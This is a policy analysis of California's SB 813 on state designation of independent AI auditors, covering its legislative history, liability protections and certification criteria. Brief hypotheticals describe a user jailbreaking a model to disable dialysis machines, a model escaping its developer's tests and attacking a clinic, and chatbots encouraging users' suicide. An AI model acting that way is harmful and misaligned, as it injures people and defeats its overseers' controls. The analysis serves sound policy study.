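The committee approved the bill 11 to 2 on July 1, with a long list of other changes. One was the sentence on evidence, which staff listed among the responses to "further stakeholder feedback" without naming who had asked for it. Others required the standards to use objective, clearly defined criteria and required the commission to align its work with existing auditing standards where practicable.

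The Chamber of Commerce still objected. It argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, banking, transportation and every other field that uses AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's ordinary procedure for making regulations, which includes public notice, comment and court review. If not, companies might have to treat the commission's standards as law without the usual safeguards. The bill did not specify whether the procedure applied, and staff suggested that McNerney might tie the standards to it.

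### August 24

On August 5, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost the state tens of millions of dollars on an ongoing basis. The state would have to hire AI experts to turn the advice of working groups into standards, take the standards through the regulatory process, and revise them as the technology changed. It would also need staff to run the commission and a portal for outside experts' proposals. The Business and Consumer Services Agency, which had opened only on July 1, would be responsible for this work.

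California's Department of Technology also objected, although the bill gave it no duties. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law, the department advises the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions. It feared that the commission would produce competing standards and recommendations, and that two state bodies would consult the same people about the same subject.

The committee put SB 813 on its suspense file that day and released it on August 13 by a vote of 11 to 3. On August 24, McNerney amended the bill to remove the commission and both levels of standard. He assigned the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which already contains the Department of Technology, so that a single agency would house both efforts. Unlike the June and July versions, the amended bill did not depend on the passage of AB 1405. It also stated explicitly for the first time that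 no company has to hire an IVO.

The legislature had a week left in its session to consider a largely new bill. On the day of the rewrite, the Assembly voted 54 to 18 to suspend one of its rules and took the bill out of the Rules Committee without a committee vote on the new text. The last amendments, on August 26, narrowed the definition of an audit to a check on a company's internal controls, processes or systems, and revised the rules on payment and independence.

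Both houses voted on August 30. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes with no votes against, although seven senators had voted no in January. The official history records the Senate vote as 37 to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the same figure in its history of the bill, but its list of roll calls has 39 to 0 with one senator absent, and it does not explain the difference. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and it became chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026.

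### What the law requires

The law gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to produce three things:

1. Requirements for applications. An auditor that wants to become an IVO must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
2. Criteria for deciding which applicants qualify. The agency has to consider their ability to assess risk, their technical staff, and their independence from the companies they assess.
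3. Procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after an IVO has misrepresented something in an audit report or let its cybersecurity lapse.

The agency must publish the requirements and criteria, with a notice that they are not a state endorsement of any AI system. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation, along with any changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

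These duties are mostly preparatory. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, sets no date for the first designation and does not expressly require anyone to be designated, whereas the 2025 bill required the attorney general to name at least one MRO. The law also drops the three-year term for designations and the power to charge applicants fees, and it appropriates no money. An understaffed agency could publish its criteria on the last day of 2027 and then review applications slowly.

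The law imposes no duties on developers, who may build, deploy and operate any AI system in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. If they do hire one, the law does not require the IVO to issue a certificate, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. The state vouches only for the auditor's expertise. Earlier versions made designating an IVO the first step toward certifying AI systems, but the enacted law defines no steps after it.

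The late changes left it unclear who can register as an IVO. An IVO is by definition an "AI auditor", meaning someone who carries out covered AI audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Yet a later clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The definition seems to exclude a laboratory that only tests whether models can help people make weapons, because it audits nobody's legal compliance, but the later clause seems to have been written for such a laboratory. The agency will probably have to settle this in its criteria.

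The sentence on evidence is also unclear. In July it covered audits carried out under a standard that the state had published, and the commission's main job was to write those standards. The commission has since been dropped, and the sentence now refers to a standard "identified under this chapter". The agency must consider existing standards when it draws up its criteria for IVOs, and its working groups are to give advice on identifying standards, but the law does not specify how a standard becomes an identified one. Until the agency decides, a developer cannot be sure which audits will count.

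### The registry in AB 1405

AB 1405 covers AI auditors, the larger group from which IVOs will come. The Senate Judiciary Committee described a 2025 version of the bill under which AI auditors would enroll with the Government Operations Agency. Enrolled auditors could perform audits required by California statutes or regulations, and companies could find them through a central list. When she and McNerney announced their partnership in 2026, Bauer-Kahan planned to expand this system into a fuller registry of independent auditors.

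An accounting firm that checks whether a chatbot operator has the legally required controls belongs on such a registry. If the firm also employs people who can measure how dangerous a model is, it can apply to become an IVO. Registration identifies firms that audit AI, and IVO designation identifies those the state considers expert in assessing risk, but neither certifies a developer.

The two bills together address a problem that had stopped several others from requiring independent audits. Earlier versions of SB 53, of the state's companion chatbot law and of a bill on AI in health care all included the requirement, but later versions dropped it. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations explained part of their resistance in a letter opposing AB 1405, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. They wrote that the AI auditing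 profession was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. The committee's staff took this at face value and concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the absence of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. If the staff were right, a state credential for auditors helps make compulsory audits possible, which is a very different purpose from SB 813's original one of providing a liability shield.

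### Executive Order N-9-26

On September 18, 2026, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which set earlier deadlines than the statute had for the state's work on AI auditors. The order also called for a study of placing IVOs inside frontier companies, with recommendations due by November 16, 2026.

The study goes well beyond the statute, which never requires a developer to let an IVO in. It also raises a practical problem for the agency's criteria. The law expects an IVO to have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and auditors who work in a company's offices and on its systems will find it harder to stay independent than auditors who visit.

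### Who supported and opposed the final bill

Just before the final votes, the Senate's staff listed Anthropic, Encode and Fathom as supporters and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) as the only opponent. OpenAI was on neither list.

Anthropic supported SB 813 as groundwork for compulsory evaluation of frontier models. In its letter, which CalMatters reproduces, it argued that an ordinary audit covers the internal controls a company needs to comply with the law, whereas IVOs would be able to test the most advanced models themselves and judge whether they could cause a catastrophe. It called the bill a "simple but important step" and said more work was needed to ensure that developers must have safeguards and let independent experts evaluate them. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing of frontier models, with the power to block a release.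 OpenAI's views on SB 813 are harder to establish, but both companies publicly supported an Illinois bill that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

Fathom argued that an earlier version of the bill would have four benefits. IVOs could revise their standards as fast as the technology changed. Experts would be central to the process. Companies would compete to be safer, because verification would give them an advantage over their rivals. Other states could also recognize California's IVOs, which might create a national standard while Congress failed to act. Fathom did not list protection from lawsuits among the benefits. The claim about competition fits the enacted law poorly, because the law has no process for verifying a company and so offers no state-defined verification that could give a company an advantage.

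BSA thought a California scheme was premature while AI auditing was still developing, and it wanted the state to rely on national and international systems for accrediting auditors. It doubted that the bill ensured IVOs would be competent and credible. It also objected to the sentence on evidence. If a court may consider that a developer had an audit, a plaintiff's lawyer may ask why another developer did not, and every careful company is then expected to have the voluntary audit. BSA preferred tools that companies already use, such as impact assessments and risk management programs, which do not involve an outside auditor.

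Many more groups had taken positions in July. The philanthropic Omidyar Network praised the two levels of standard, and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the idea of a permanent body to update them. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, backed the bill because the commission had recommended a central entity for AI policy. The August rewrite removed all of these features, and none of the three groups was on the final list of supporters. TechNet, which had opposed the bill for adding to a patchwork of state rules, was not on the final list of opponents either. Staff compiled that list within days of the rewrite, so a group's absence from it is weak evidence that the group had changed its mind.

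### Why the protection disappeared

McNerney agreed to replace immunity with the presumption after the Judiciary Committee's staff objected to immunity. The record contains no comparable explanation for his later decision to drop the presumption, so his reasons must be inferred from the circumstances. He made that change through what the official history calls "author's amendments", before any hearing in 2026.

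Cost was probably one reason for the redesign. The bill had been stuck in the Appropriations Committee since May 2025, and the committee's staff had identified costs from the attorney general's new duties and from the presumption's effect on the courts. The January text eliminated both, and the same committee passed it within three weeks. But the January text also created a new commission, which would have cost money, so saving money cannot explain the whole redesign.

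The shield had also hurt the bill politically. Consumer Attorneys of California and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the 2025 bill because of the protection it gave developers. The technology industry's main associations opposed it despite that protection. They wanted California to use established standards bodies, and they complained that the MRO structure left too little room for industry's views. At the April 2025 hearing, the recorded supporters were 21 individuals and Fathom, which hoped to become an MRO. Dropping the shield therefore removed the consumer groups' main objection and lost the bill very little support from developers.

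The sponsors could also make their case without the liability shield. The legislative findings at the start of the 2025 bill included the claims that reducing litigation risk would encourage investment and careful conduct, and that meeting the standards would give a company a strong market advantage. When McNerney wrote new findings in June 2026, he left out litigation and emphasized standards that experts, companies and the public would develop together.

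Anthropic is the only frontier developer among the organizations that CalMatters lists as taking a position on any version of SB 813. Its recorded support came after the legal protection had been removed, and it asked the state to go further and require independent evaluation. One company's letter doesn't show what other developers would have accepted in 2025, but it is some evidence against the scheme's assumption that developers need protection from lawsuits before they will let outsiders check their work.

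## What legal protection certification would bring, and whether developers would seek it

Suppose a man gets around the safeguards of a certified AI model and has it write code that shuts down a clinic's dialysis machines, leaving a patient with lasting injuries. The man has no money, so she sues the model's developer, arguing that a careful company would have stopped its model from writing the code. Duty and causation, two elements of negligence, may be hard to prove whatever legal protection the developer has, because a stranger's crime came between the developer's conduct and her injury. Assume she can prove both, so the case depends on how careful the developer was.

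### One lawsuit under four rules

The March 2025 version of SB 813 made certification an affirmative defense. A developer would have to prove only that its model was certified when the injury occurred. The injured person could then win only by proving intentional misconduct, which staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called "an extremely high bar". She would bear the loss if the developer was merely careless, even grossly so. If the certificate lapsed the day before the injury, the developer could not use the defense, even if the model was certified when it was released and when it was misused.

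Under the April 2025 amendment, the court presumes that the developer took due care unless the patient brings evidence that it did not. If she does, and then persuades the jury that the developer was negligent, the developer pays damages.

Ball designed his safe harbor for this kind of case, in which a user misuses a model and hurts somebody else. The developer would have to show that it was certified and that the injury came from misuse. Ball does not specify who would have to prove the exceptions for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, but the patient would probably have to. If the developer was merely careless, the patient would bear the loss. The safe harbor would not apply if the model had escaped from the developer's tests and attacked the clinic by itself, because Ball leaves developers fully liable for harm from their own use of their models.

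Under the enacted law, the patient has to prove negligence in the usual way. The developer may tell the jury about an audit if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. The text makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but does not mention the result. A developer that failed its audit would gain little by bringing it up, since the patient's lawyer would then ask about the findings. Another clause provides that nobody is liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard, which appears to let the patient use such a failure as part of her case.

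The table shows who bears the loss under each rule, assuming that the patient can prove what the developer did.

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was grossly negligent or reckless | Developer meant to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense (March 2025) | Patient | Patient | Patient | Developer |
| Rebuttable presumption (April 2025) | Patient | Developer | Developer | Developer |
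| Safe harbor for misuse (Ball) | Patient | Patient | Developer | Developer |
| Audit as evidence (enacted) | Patient | Developer | Developer | Developer |

### How little evidence can overcome a presumption

The presumption and the enacted clause give the same results in the table, so they can differ only in what the patient has to do to win. Under the May 2025 text, which the Senate Appropriations Committee summarized, she could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". The bill did not specify how strong that evidence had to be. An expert's testimony that rival models refuse the same request might well have been enough.

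California law recognizes two kinds of rebuttable presumption. The first disappears once the opposing party presents enough evidence to support a contrary finding, and the jury then decides as though the presumption had never existed. The second stays in place unless the opposing party proves the contrary. SB 813's wording is closer to the first kind, but the difference hardly matters for the dialysis patient. She already has to prove that the developer was careless, and a judge would dismiss her case if she had no evidence of it. A presumption that the developer was careful therefore requires nothing more of her.

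The presumption could still help developers in small ways. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, and the presumption might block that inference. The phrase "the court finds" might also let a judge weigh the patient's evidence before a jury heard it. A developer could use that to try to end the case before the patient obtained its internal documents. Lawyers would have argued over how far this power went.

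The presumption would also have done little against strict liability claims. As Ball recounts, courts have long applied strict liability to many products, making the seller of a defective product liable however careful it was. If a court treated an AI model as such a product, a presumption of due care would hardly help the developer. The March defense would have defeated these claims too, because it covered any claim for injury or property damage that didn't involve intentional misconduct. McNerney's amendment therefore replaced a defense that would have ended most cases with a rule that might have changed the outcome of very few.

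### The case against lawsuits over misuse

Ball objects to making developers pay for what their customers do, but not to tort law in general. He thinks tort law will deal reasonably well with most of the harm that people and businesses cause when they use AI, and that it adapts to new technology better than laws written in advance against imagined dangers. He would also let victims sue developers for accidents such as an employee's fall at OpenAI's headquarters or a Google data center explosion that damages the house next door.

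Ball's main argument is an analogy with what he calls platform technologies, such as railroads, electricity, telephones and the internet. A power company is liable if it neglects its lines and they start a fire, but not if a customer misuses electricity. Similarly, the victims of a telephone scam cannot sue the phone company. Ball expects AI to become a similar foundation for the rest of the economy. He argues that holding its developers liable for every misuse would therefore make them liable for harms throughout society, which no company could pay for.

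The analogy supports only part of his scheme. Ball acknowledges that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, and says they are protected because statutes and regulators handle the harm better than courts do. But that regulation is compulsory, while his certification is voluntary. AI developers also have more control over misuse than a power company does. The safeguards Ball wants include monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and a power company can do little of either.

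Ball also argues that AI undermines a usual limit on negligence, the rule that a company is liable only for harm it could reasonably foresee. People can use intelligence for anything, so a developer could foresee almost any harm. He imagines a world in which humans still have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, fences it off, and sells the water. The seller plainly should not be liable for everything that anyone ever does with intelligence, but negligence law would not require that, because the victim also has to prove that the seller failed to take reasonable care. Selling the water to every customer alike is different from selling it to a man who has just announced that he plans to poison his neighbors.

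Ball's practical complaints are stronger. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few precedents to help developers learn what the law requires. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners and that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and someone was hurt, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the accident.

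Developers of open-weight models would be in a particularly difficult position because they cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. Ball infers that a plaintiff could always point to some precaution that the open developer had failed to take, which would make it liable in practice however careful it was. This may exaggerate the risk, since a jury is supposed to ask what a reasonable company would do in the defendant's position, though it might well decide that a reasonable company would not have released the model at all.

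Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards for developers, in whatever order accidents reached the courts. He thinks a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month, at a time when it is competing with China and "every month matters".

Compensation is the weakest part of Ball's case. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort litigation, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines, without a suit against the manufacturer, delivers about 85% to victims. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund, but his framework does not include one. The dialysis patient can now bring a slow and expensive lawsuit against the developer, but under the framework would have no claim against it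 if it was merely careless.

Ball thinks developers should bear some of the burden of misuse. He describes an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day, leaving the police to deal with each one while the developer has little obligation to prevent them. He calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave that burden to law enforcement and taxpayers. He would have certifiers require precautions in advance instead of having juries award damages afterward. The certifier's standards would therefore have to replace nearly all the pressure that lawsuits now put on a certified developer to prevent misuse.

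### The objections to immunity

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that certification could justify this legal protection, because no certifier can foresee every risk of a system that keeps changing and operates in an open-ended environment. They gave two examples. In the first, the operator of a fleet of self-driving cars could send out vehicles it knew to be unsafe and owe a victim's family nothing. In the second, a certified application runs a companion chatbot that encourages its users to kill themselves. A separate bill, SB 243, would have given a victim's family an express right to sue the chatbot's operator, but SB 813 would have restricted the family's claim.

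The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that good standards would make a special defense unnecessary, and that under poor standards the defense would take away the rights of people the certifier failed to protect. This argument overlooks the certainty that developers would be paying for. A company that has to argue its compliance to a jury still pays its lawyers and doesn't know how the case will end. An affirmative defense would remove most of that uncertainty, but people who would otherwise have won their cases would lose them.

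The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity jointly opposed the bill. In their example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger airplane. The drone's developer would escape liability unless it had meant to shoot down the plane, even if it had recklessly cut corners to get its product to market. The coalition pointed out that the defense would hold even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate and the attorney general had begun to act against the certifier, because the certificate only had to be in force at the time. They asked McNerney to remove the defense and thought the best alternative was to require AI developers to accept regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

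Most of these examples are stronger objections to the breadth of SB 813 than to a safe harbor confined to misuse. Ball would not apply his framework to self-driving cars or drones, and he would withdraw protection from a reckless developer. The chatbot's users were not misusing it when it encouraged them to kill themselves, so his safe harbor should not cover their deaths. It also would not block a claim under a statute such as SB 243, because he limits the protection to tort law.

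What counts as misuse could still be disputed. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot on a certified developer's model and ignores the developer's instructions about vulnerable users, and a teenager dies. The developer would argue that the chatbot company, its customer, had misused the model. The family would answer that the model itself had behaved badly. Under Ball's rule, the developer's liability for ordinary carelessness would depend on which description the court accepted. Lawyers would fight over that question in many cases, making the safe harbor less predictable than it appears.

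### Weaker versions of the safe harbor

Ball offered several compromises. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to harm below a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the ceiling, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection.

A ceiling would keep the threat of a lawsuit for the most harmful cases, which worry critics of immunity most. It would not help the dialysis patient, whose loss is far below $500 million. If protection ended completely at the ceiling, a careless developer would owe nothing for $499 million in damage but could owe the full amount for $501 million. Somebody would also have to measure the damage before a court could decide which rule applied. Ball recognized that this is difficult without a lawsuit, which his proposal is meant to avoid, and suggested that the statute name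 a neutral third party to do it.

Another version would give the developer a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims instead of a full safe harbor against claims over misuse. Ball thought this would preserve the spirit of the proposal, especially in a federal law, but that some developers might then decline to take part. McNerney chose much the same compromise a few weeks later. If a presumption adds as little protection as SB 813's wording suggests, Ball was right that some developers might decline.

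Legislators could also extend the scheme beyond physical harm and property loss. If certifiers checked for algorithmic bias, for example, Ball would give certified developers corresponding protection from civil rights claims. Each new subject that certifiers covered would therefore limit another group's right to sue.

### Other laws that reward compliance

Ohio has tried a similar bargain in cybersecurity. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code gives a business an affirmative defense if it maintains and follows a written cybersecurity program that protects personal information and reasonably conforms to an industry-recognized framework. According to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis of the law, the business can choose among ten frameworks. The defense applies only to tort claims over data breaches, and only in an Ohio court or under Ohio law. Customers can still sue for breach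 of contract or under another statute.

The Ohio law has no certifiers. A business that suffers a breach has to convince the court that its program conformed to the framework and that it followed the program. The court therefore examines the company's conduct after the fact, as in a negligence case, but measures it against a published framework. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the court would have looked only at whether a certificate was in force. Ohio's approach gives a company less certainty but its customers more protection against a poor inspection.

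It is unclear whether the Ohio defense has made companies more careful. No reported court decision seems to have been decided by it, but it may still have helped companies, because most cases settle and a company with a good defense may settle for less without any public record of why. Still, a legislature that wanted to copy the idea for AI would have little evidence that businesses adopt better security to earn the defense.

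Texas offers a narrower reward in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as systems meant to incite self-harm or crime, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through red teaming or through an internal review conducted while it substantially complies with a recognized framework like NIST's for generative AI. This defense applies to the attorney general's claims under the act and would not stop the dialysis patient from suing for negligence, so it is a poor model for the bargain that Ball proposed. The act is also too new to provide much evidence of how companies respond.

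Ohio's House Bill 628, which is before the legislature, is more similar to SB 813. It would have the attorney general license IVOs, and it would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for injury or property damage caused by an AI model or system that an IVO has verified, according to a bill analysis published by the Ohio Legislature. A committee held hearings on the bill in March 2026, and a representative of Fathom testified in favor, according to the witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Fathom was therefore supporting a bill with legal protection in Ohio after McNerney had removed the protection from the California bill that Fathom sponsored. Ohio's presumption against liability may be stronger than California's presumption of reasonable care, because it might also cover claims that don't depend on whether the developer took reasonable care.

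### The decision to join

A developer deciding whether to volunteer will compare what certification costs with what it saves. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million judgment over harm from its AI, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose also that certification costs $6 million a year, including the audit, staff time, and any precautions the developer would not otherwise have taken. If legal protection is the only benefit, certification saves money only if it removes more than 60% of the expected loss.

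The four rules perform very differently on this test. The comparison assumes half of the exposure comes from misuse by other people and half from everything else. The percentages below are guesses based on each rule's scope and strength.

| Rule | Share of exposure removed | Yearly saving | Gain or loss after paying $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense (March 2025) | 95% | $9.5 million | Gain of $3.5 million |
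| Safe harbor for misuse (Ball) | 45% | $4.5 million | Loss of $1.5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption (April 2025) | 10% | $1 million | Loss of $5 million |
| Audit as evidence (enacted) | 5% | $0.5 million | Loss of $5.5 million |

Ball's safe harbor removes 45% of the developer's exposure. It covers only the half that comes from misuse, and its exceptions for reckless and similar conduct leave a tenth of that half exposed. With these exceptions, the safe harbor would pay for itself only if misuse accounted for more than two-thirds of the exposure, so the result depends on what kinds of lawsuits developers face.

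The benefit to developers is smaller still because state law governs most tort claims, and one state cannot protect a developer from liability under another state's law. If California accounted for 40% of the exposure, even the March 2025 defense would remove only 95% of that 40%, or 38% of the total, and save $3.8 million. A federal law, which Ball preferred, would avoid this problem.

Expected values don't reflect how much a company wants to avoid bankruptcy. A small developer that could not survive a $500 million judgment might pay more than the expected loss of $10 million a year to avoid a 2% annual chance of one. A very large developer could absorb the judgment and would have less reason to pay extra. The protection is therefore likely to appeal most to developers with the least money, although the scheme is mainly meant to check those with the most powerful models.

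The protection may also attract careless developers more than careful ones. A careful company with a 1% chance of the same judgment has an expected loss of $5 million, so it would not pay $6 million even for complete immunity. A careless company with a 4% chance has an expected loss of $20 million and would gain $14 million by joining. Only a demanding standard can prevent this, because it would force the careless company to spend heavily to pass. If passing cost more than $20 million, the company would stay out or find a cheaper way to improve its practices.

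A voluntary certifier cannot impose requirements that cost a developer more than certification is worth to it. Suppose the certifier wants further tests that would cost the developer $5 million a year and spare the public $20 million a year in expected harm. Most of that harm would never lead to a judgment, perhaps because victims could not trace their injuries to the model or because a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. The tests are worth doing, but they would raise the cost of certification from $6 million to $11 million. Even complete protection from lawsuits is worth only $10 million to the developer, so it would leave the scheme. A compulsory rule could require the tests, but a voluntary scheme can do so only if the legislature gives the developer another reward.

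### Whether developers face a serious threat of liability

The figures also illustrate Leicht's objection that the bargain appeals to developers only while they fear liability. If the chance of a $500 million judgment fell from 2% to 1%, the expected loss would be $5 million, and even full protection would not justify spending $6 million on certification. A state that made its liability law more reasonable would therefore drive developers away from its own certification scheme.

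Ball told Leicht in a comment that he rejected the "casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht replied that Ball's proposal would keep that liability in place, because the threat of being returned to it makes developers join. He expanded the argument in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* with the example of a developer whose new model is largely safe but open to some misuse that nobody can prevent. If the developer trusted the courts to recognize that it had taken reasonable care, it would have little reason to submit to a certifier.

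Ball would let developers choose between certification and ordinary tort liability, as a market test of some people's view that tort law is both more effective and less burdensome. Leicht answered that if liability is as bad as Ball describes, developers have to do almost anything to avoid it, so their choice of certification would be little evidence of its quality. Another flaw in the test is that developers would choose the system that suits them, and the people their models might injure would have no say.

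Ball's own history of tort law supports Leicht's hope that legislatures could reform liability directly. Starting in the 1960s, American courts made it much easier to hold manufacturers liable. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment, along with day-care providers and some towns, could not afford insurance or could not get it. According to Ball, the system became more predictable after states capped some kinds of damages, tightened the rules on scientific evidence and created defenses for companies that had complied with federal standards. The reforms took decades, which may be too slow for AI, but they did not depend on companies volunteering.

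How much liability developers face is uncertain. Ball thought tort law almost certainly already applies to them for at least some kinds of harm, but that courts or legislatures had yet to settle which. Lawsuits have begun to test this. In 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

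These suits make the threat of liability more real than it was when Ball wrote, but they differ from the dialysis patient's case. The patient blames a developer for failing to stop a criminal, whereas these plaintiffs blame the way a chatbot treated its own user. A safe harbor for misuse might not cover their claims, in which case it would reduce developers' exposure less than Ball's account suggests. A developer might respond that such claims do involve misuse, as OpenAI did when it argued in its answer to the parents' suit that their son's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Because the Florida case settled, no jury decided what a careful chatbot company should have done, which supports Ball's complaint that settlements leave the law unclear.

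California's legislature has been adding to the pressure. SB 243, the companion chatbot bill, became law in 2025. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, AB 316, another bill from that year, was meant to stop defendants from arguing that their AI had caused the harm autonomously. Measures like these make certification more attractive by raising the value of legal protection, while easing liability law would make it less attractive.

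### Rewards other than legal protection

Certification might also have commercial benefits. Suppose a certificate lowers a developer's insurance premium by $2 million a year and brings in contracts worth $3 million in profit. Legal protection would then need to be worth only $1 million to cover the rest of the certificate's $6 million cost. On the figures above, even the weak presumption of April 2025 would be worth that much.

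An insurer might charge a certified developer less because an outside expert has examined its precautions. But part of any discount would reflect the legal protection, because the insurer would expect to pay fewer judgments. A developer that added the whole discount to the full value of the protection would count that part twice. Only a discount for being safer is a separate benefit, and insurers would offer it only if they trusted the certifier to tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

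Governments could reward certification by buying AI only from certified developers. If certified systems were more expensive, taxpayers would bear the cost rather than injured people. The enacted SB 813 includes no such preference.

Certification could also improve a developer's reputation with customers, as Ball expects. A bank that cannot judge a model's safety may pay more for one that an expert has checked. This advantage would shrink as more developers earned certificates, but going without one would then hurt a developer more, because customers would ask why. The clause on evidence in the enacted SB 813 might create similar pressure. It gives a company very little protection, but a company that shared BSA's fear that courts would come to expect audits would still have a reason to hire an auditor.

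A legislature that wanted developers to volunteer could start with rewards that take nothing from injured people, then add only enough legal protection to cover any shortfall. In the example, rewards worth $5 million would leave a shortfall of $1 million. If the rewards were worth more than $6 million, developers would join without legal protection, and a safe harbor would only transfer money to them from people like the dialysis patient.

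## What certifiers would check, and how vague the criteria are

A certification scheme needs designation criteria, which the state uses to decide which certifiers to authorize, and certification criteria, which certifiers use to decide which developers to pass. When OSHA authorizes a testing laboratory, it can concentrate on the laboratory's equipment, staff and independence because outside bodies have already written detailed test standards for the products. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent, so unless the state supplies one, the certifier decides for itself what counts as safe.

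### The wording of the 2025 bill

The March 2025 version of SB 813 required the attorney general to decide whether an applicant's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models and applications the applicant would certify. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the factors in that decision included the "viability and rigor" of the applicant's evaluation methods. None of the factors specified how much risk was acceptable. Suppose one applicant would certify a model with a 1% yearly chance of contributing to somebody's death, and another would accept no more than 0.01%. The attorney general could compare their staff and methods, but the bill gave no basis for rejecting either figure.

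The attorney general also had to judge whether the applicant's "plan to develop measurable standards" was adequate. The state could therefore designate a certifier that had not yet finished its standards, and developers might learn the actual requirements only afterward.

Under the bill's definition of an MRO, which Legiplex reproduces, the certifier's job included certifying that developers exercised "heightened care" and complied with standards based on best practices for preventing injury and property damage. Negligence law expects reasonable care, so "heightened" presumably means something more, but the bill did not specify how much more. A developer that spends two weeks on red teaming while its rivals spend one has taken more care, even if finding the serious flaws would take three months. Best practices are a similarly weak standard, because those of a young industry may still be poor.

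The bill was more specific about the subjects a plan had to cover. An applicant had to describe how developers would disclose incidents and the risks they detected, how it would protect whistleblowers at certified companies, and how developers would fix problems found after certification. An applicant that planned to use outside security firms also had to explain how it would train and certify them. But the list of subjects did not show which answers were good enough. One plan might require developers to report a serious incident within a day and another might allow them a year, and both would cover disclosure.

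### Who objected, and to what

The California Chamber of Commerce wanted to know what would count as "significant harm", "systemic failure" and an "incident report". The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a certified system caused significant harm. TechNet feared that certifiers with an academic outlook would emphasize public disclosures and overlook internal work such as risk testing and safeguards for particular products. It preferred established standards bodies, which it said the state's Air Resources Board and Department of Motor Vehicles had used successfully.

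The coalition of CITED, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity accused the legislature of delegating too much with too little direction. It called the attorney general's responsibilities "too general and constrained". It thought the bill left certifiers too much discretion to grant and withdraw certificates, and it wanted clear, enforceable definitions before lawmakers gave such decisions to private bodies. It also pointed out that vague qualifiers limited the attorney general's power to revoke a designation. A certifier's plan had to be "materially" misleading, or its departures from the plan had to be systematic. A certifier that often broke its own rules could argue that each breach was an isolated mistake.

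The business groups disliked vague criteria because a developer might fail for reasons it could not have predicted. The coalition disliked them because a careless developer might pass and nobody could show that the certifier was wrong. The second danger is greater in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects unfair treatment can stay out, while the people a careless developer's model might injure have no such choice.

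The "reasonable care" standard in negligence law is hardly more precise than "heightened care", but courts have long applied it in trials where a jury hears from both sides and a higher court can correct legal errors. Under the 2025 bill, a certifier would have decided before any injury, largely on evidence from the developer, with nobody representing the people who might later be hurt. The full defense in the March version would have made that decision final in nearly every lawsuit. The vagueness mattered less once the certificate carried less legal weight.

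In April 2025, McNerney added baseline requirements for certifiers' plans. These could have made the designation criteria clearer, but they would not necessarily have clarified "heightened care", which each certifier would still have interpreted under its own plan.

### The reply that certifiers should discover the standard

Supporters of the bill answered that precise rules would soon be out of date. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate committee that nobody can foresee what AI will be able to do or when, so independent experts should devise the standards. In a 2026 letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements in a statute may be obsolete before anyone applies them.

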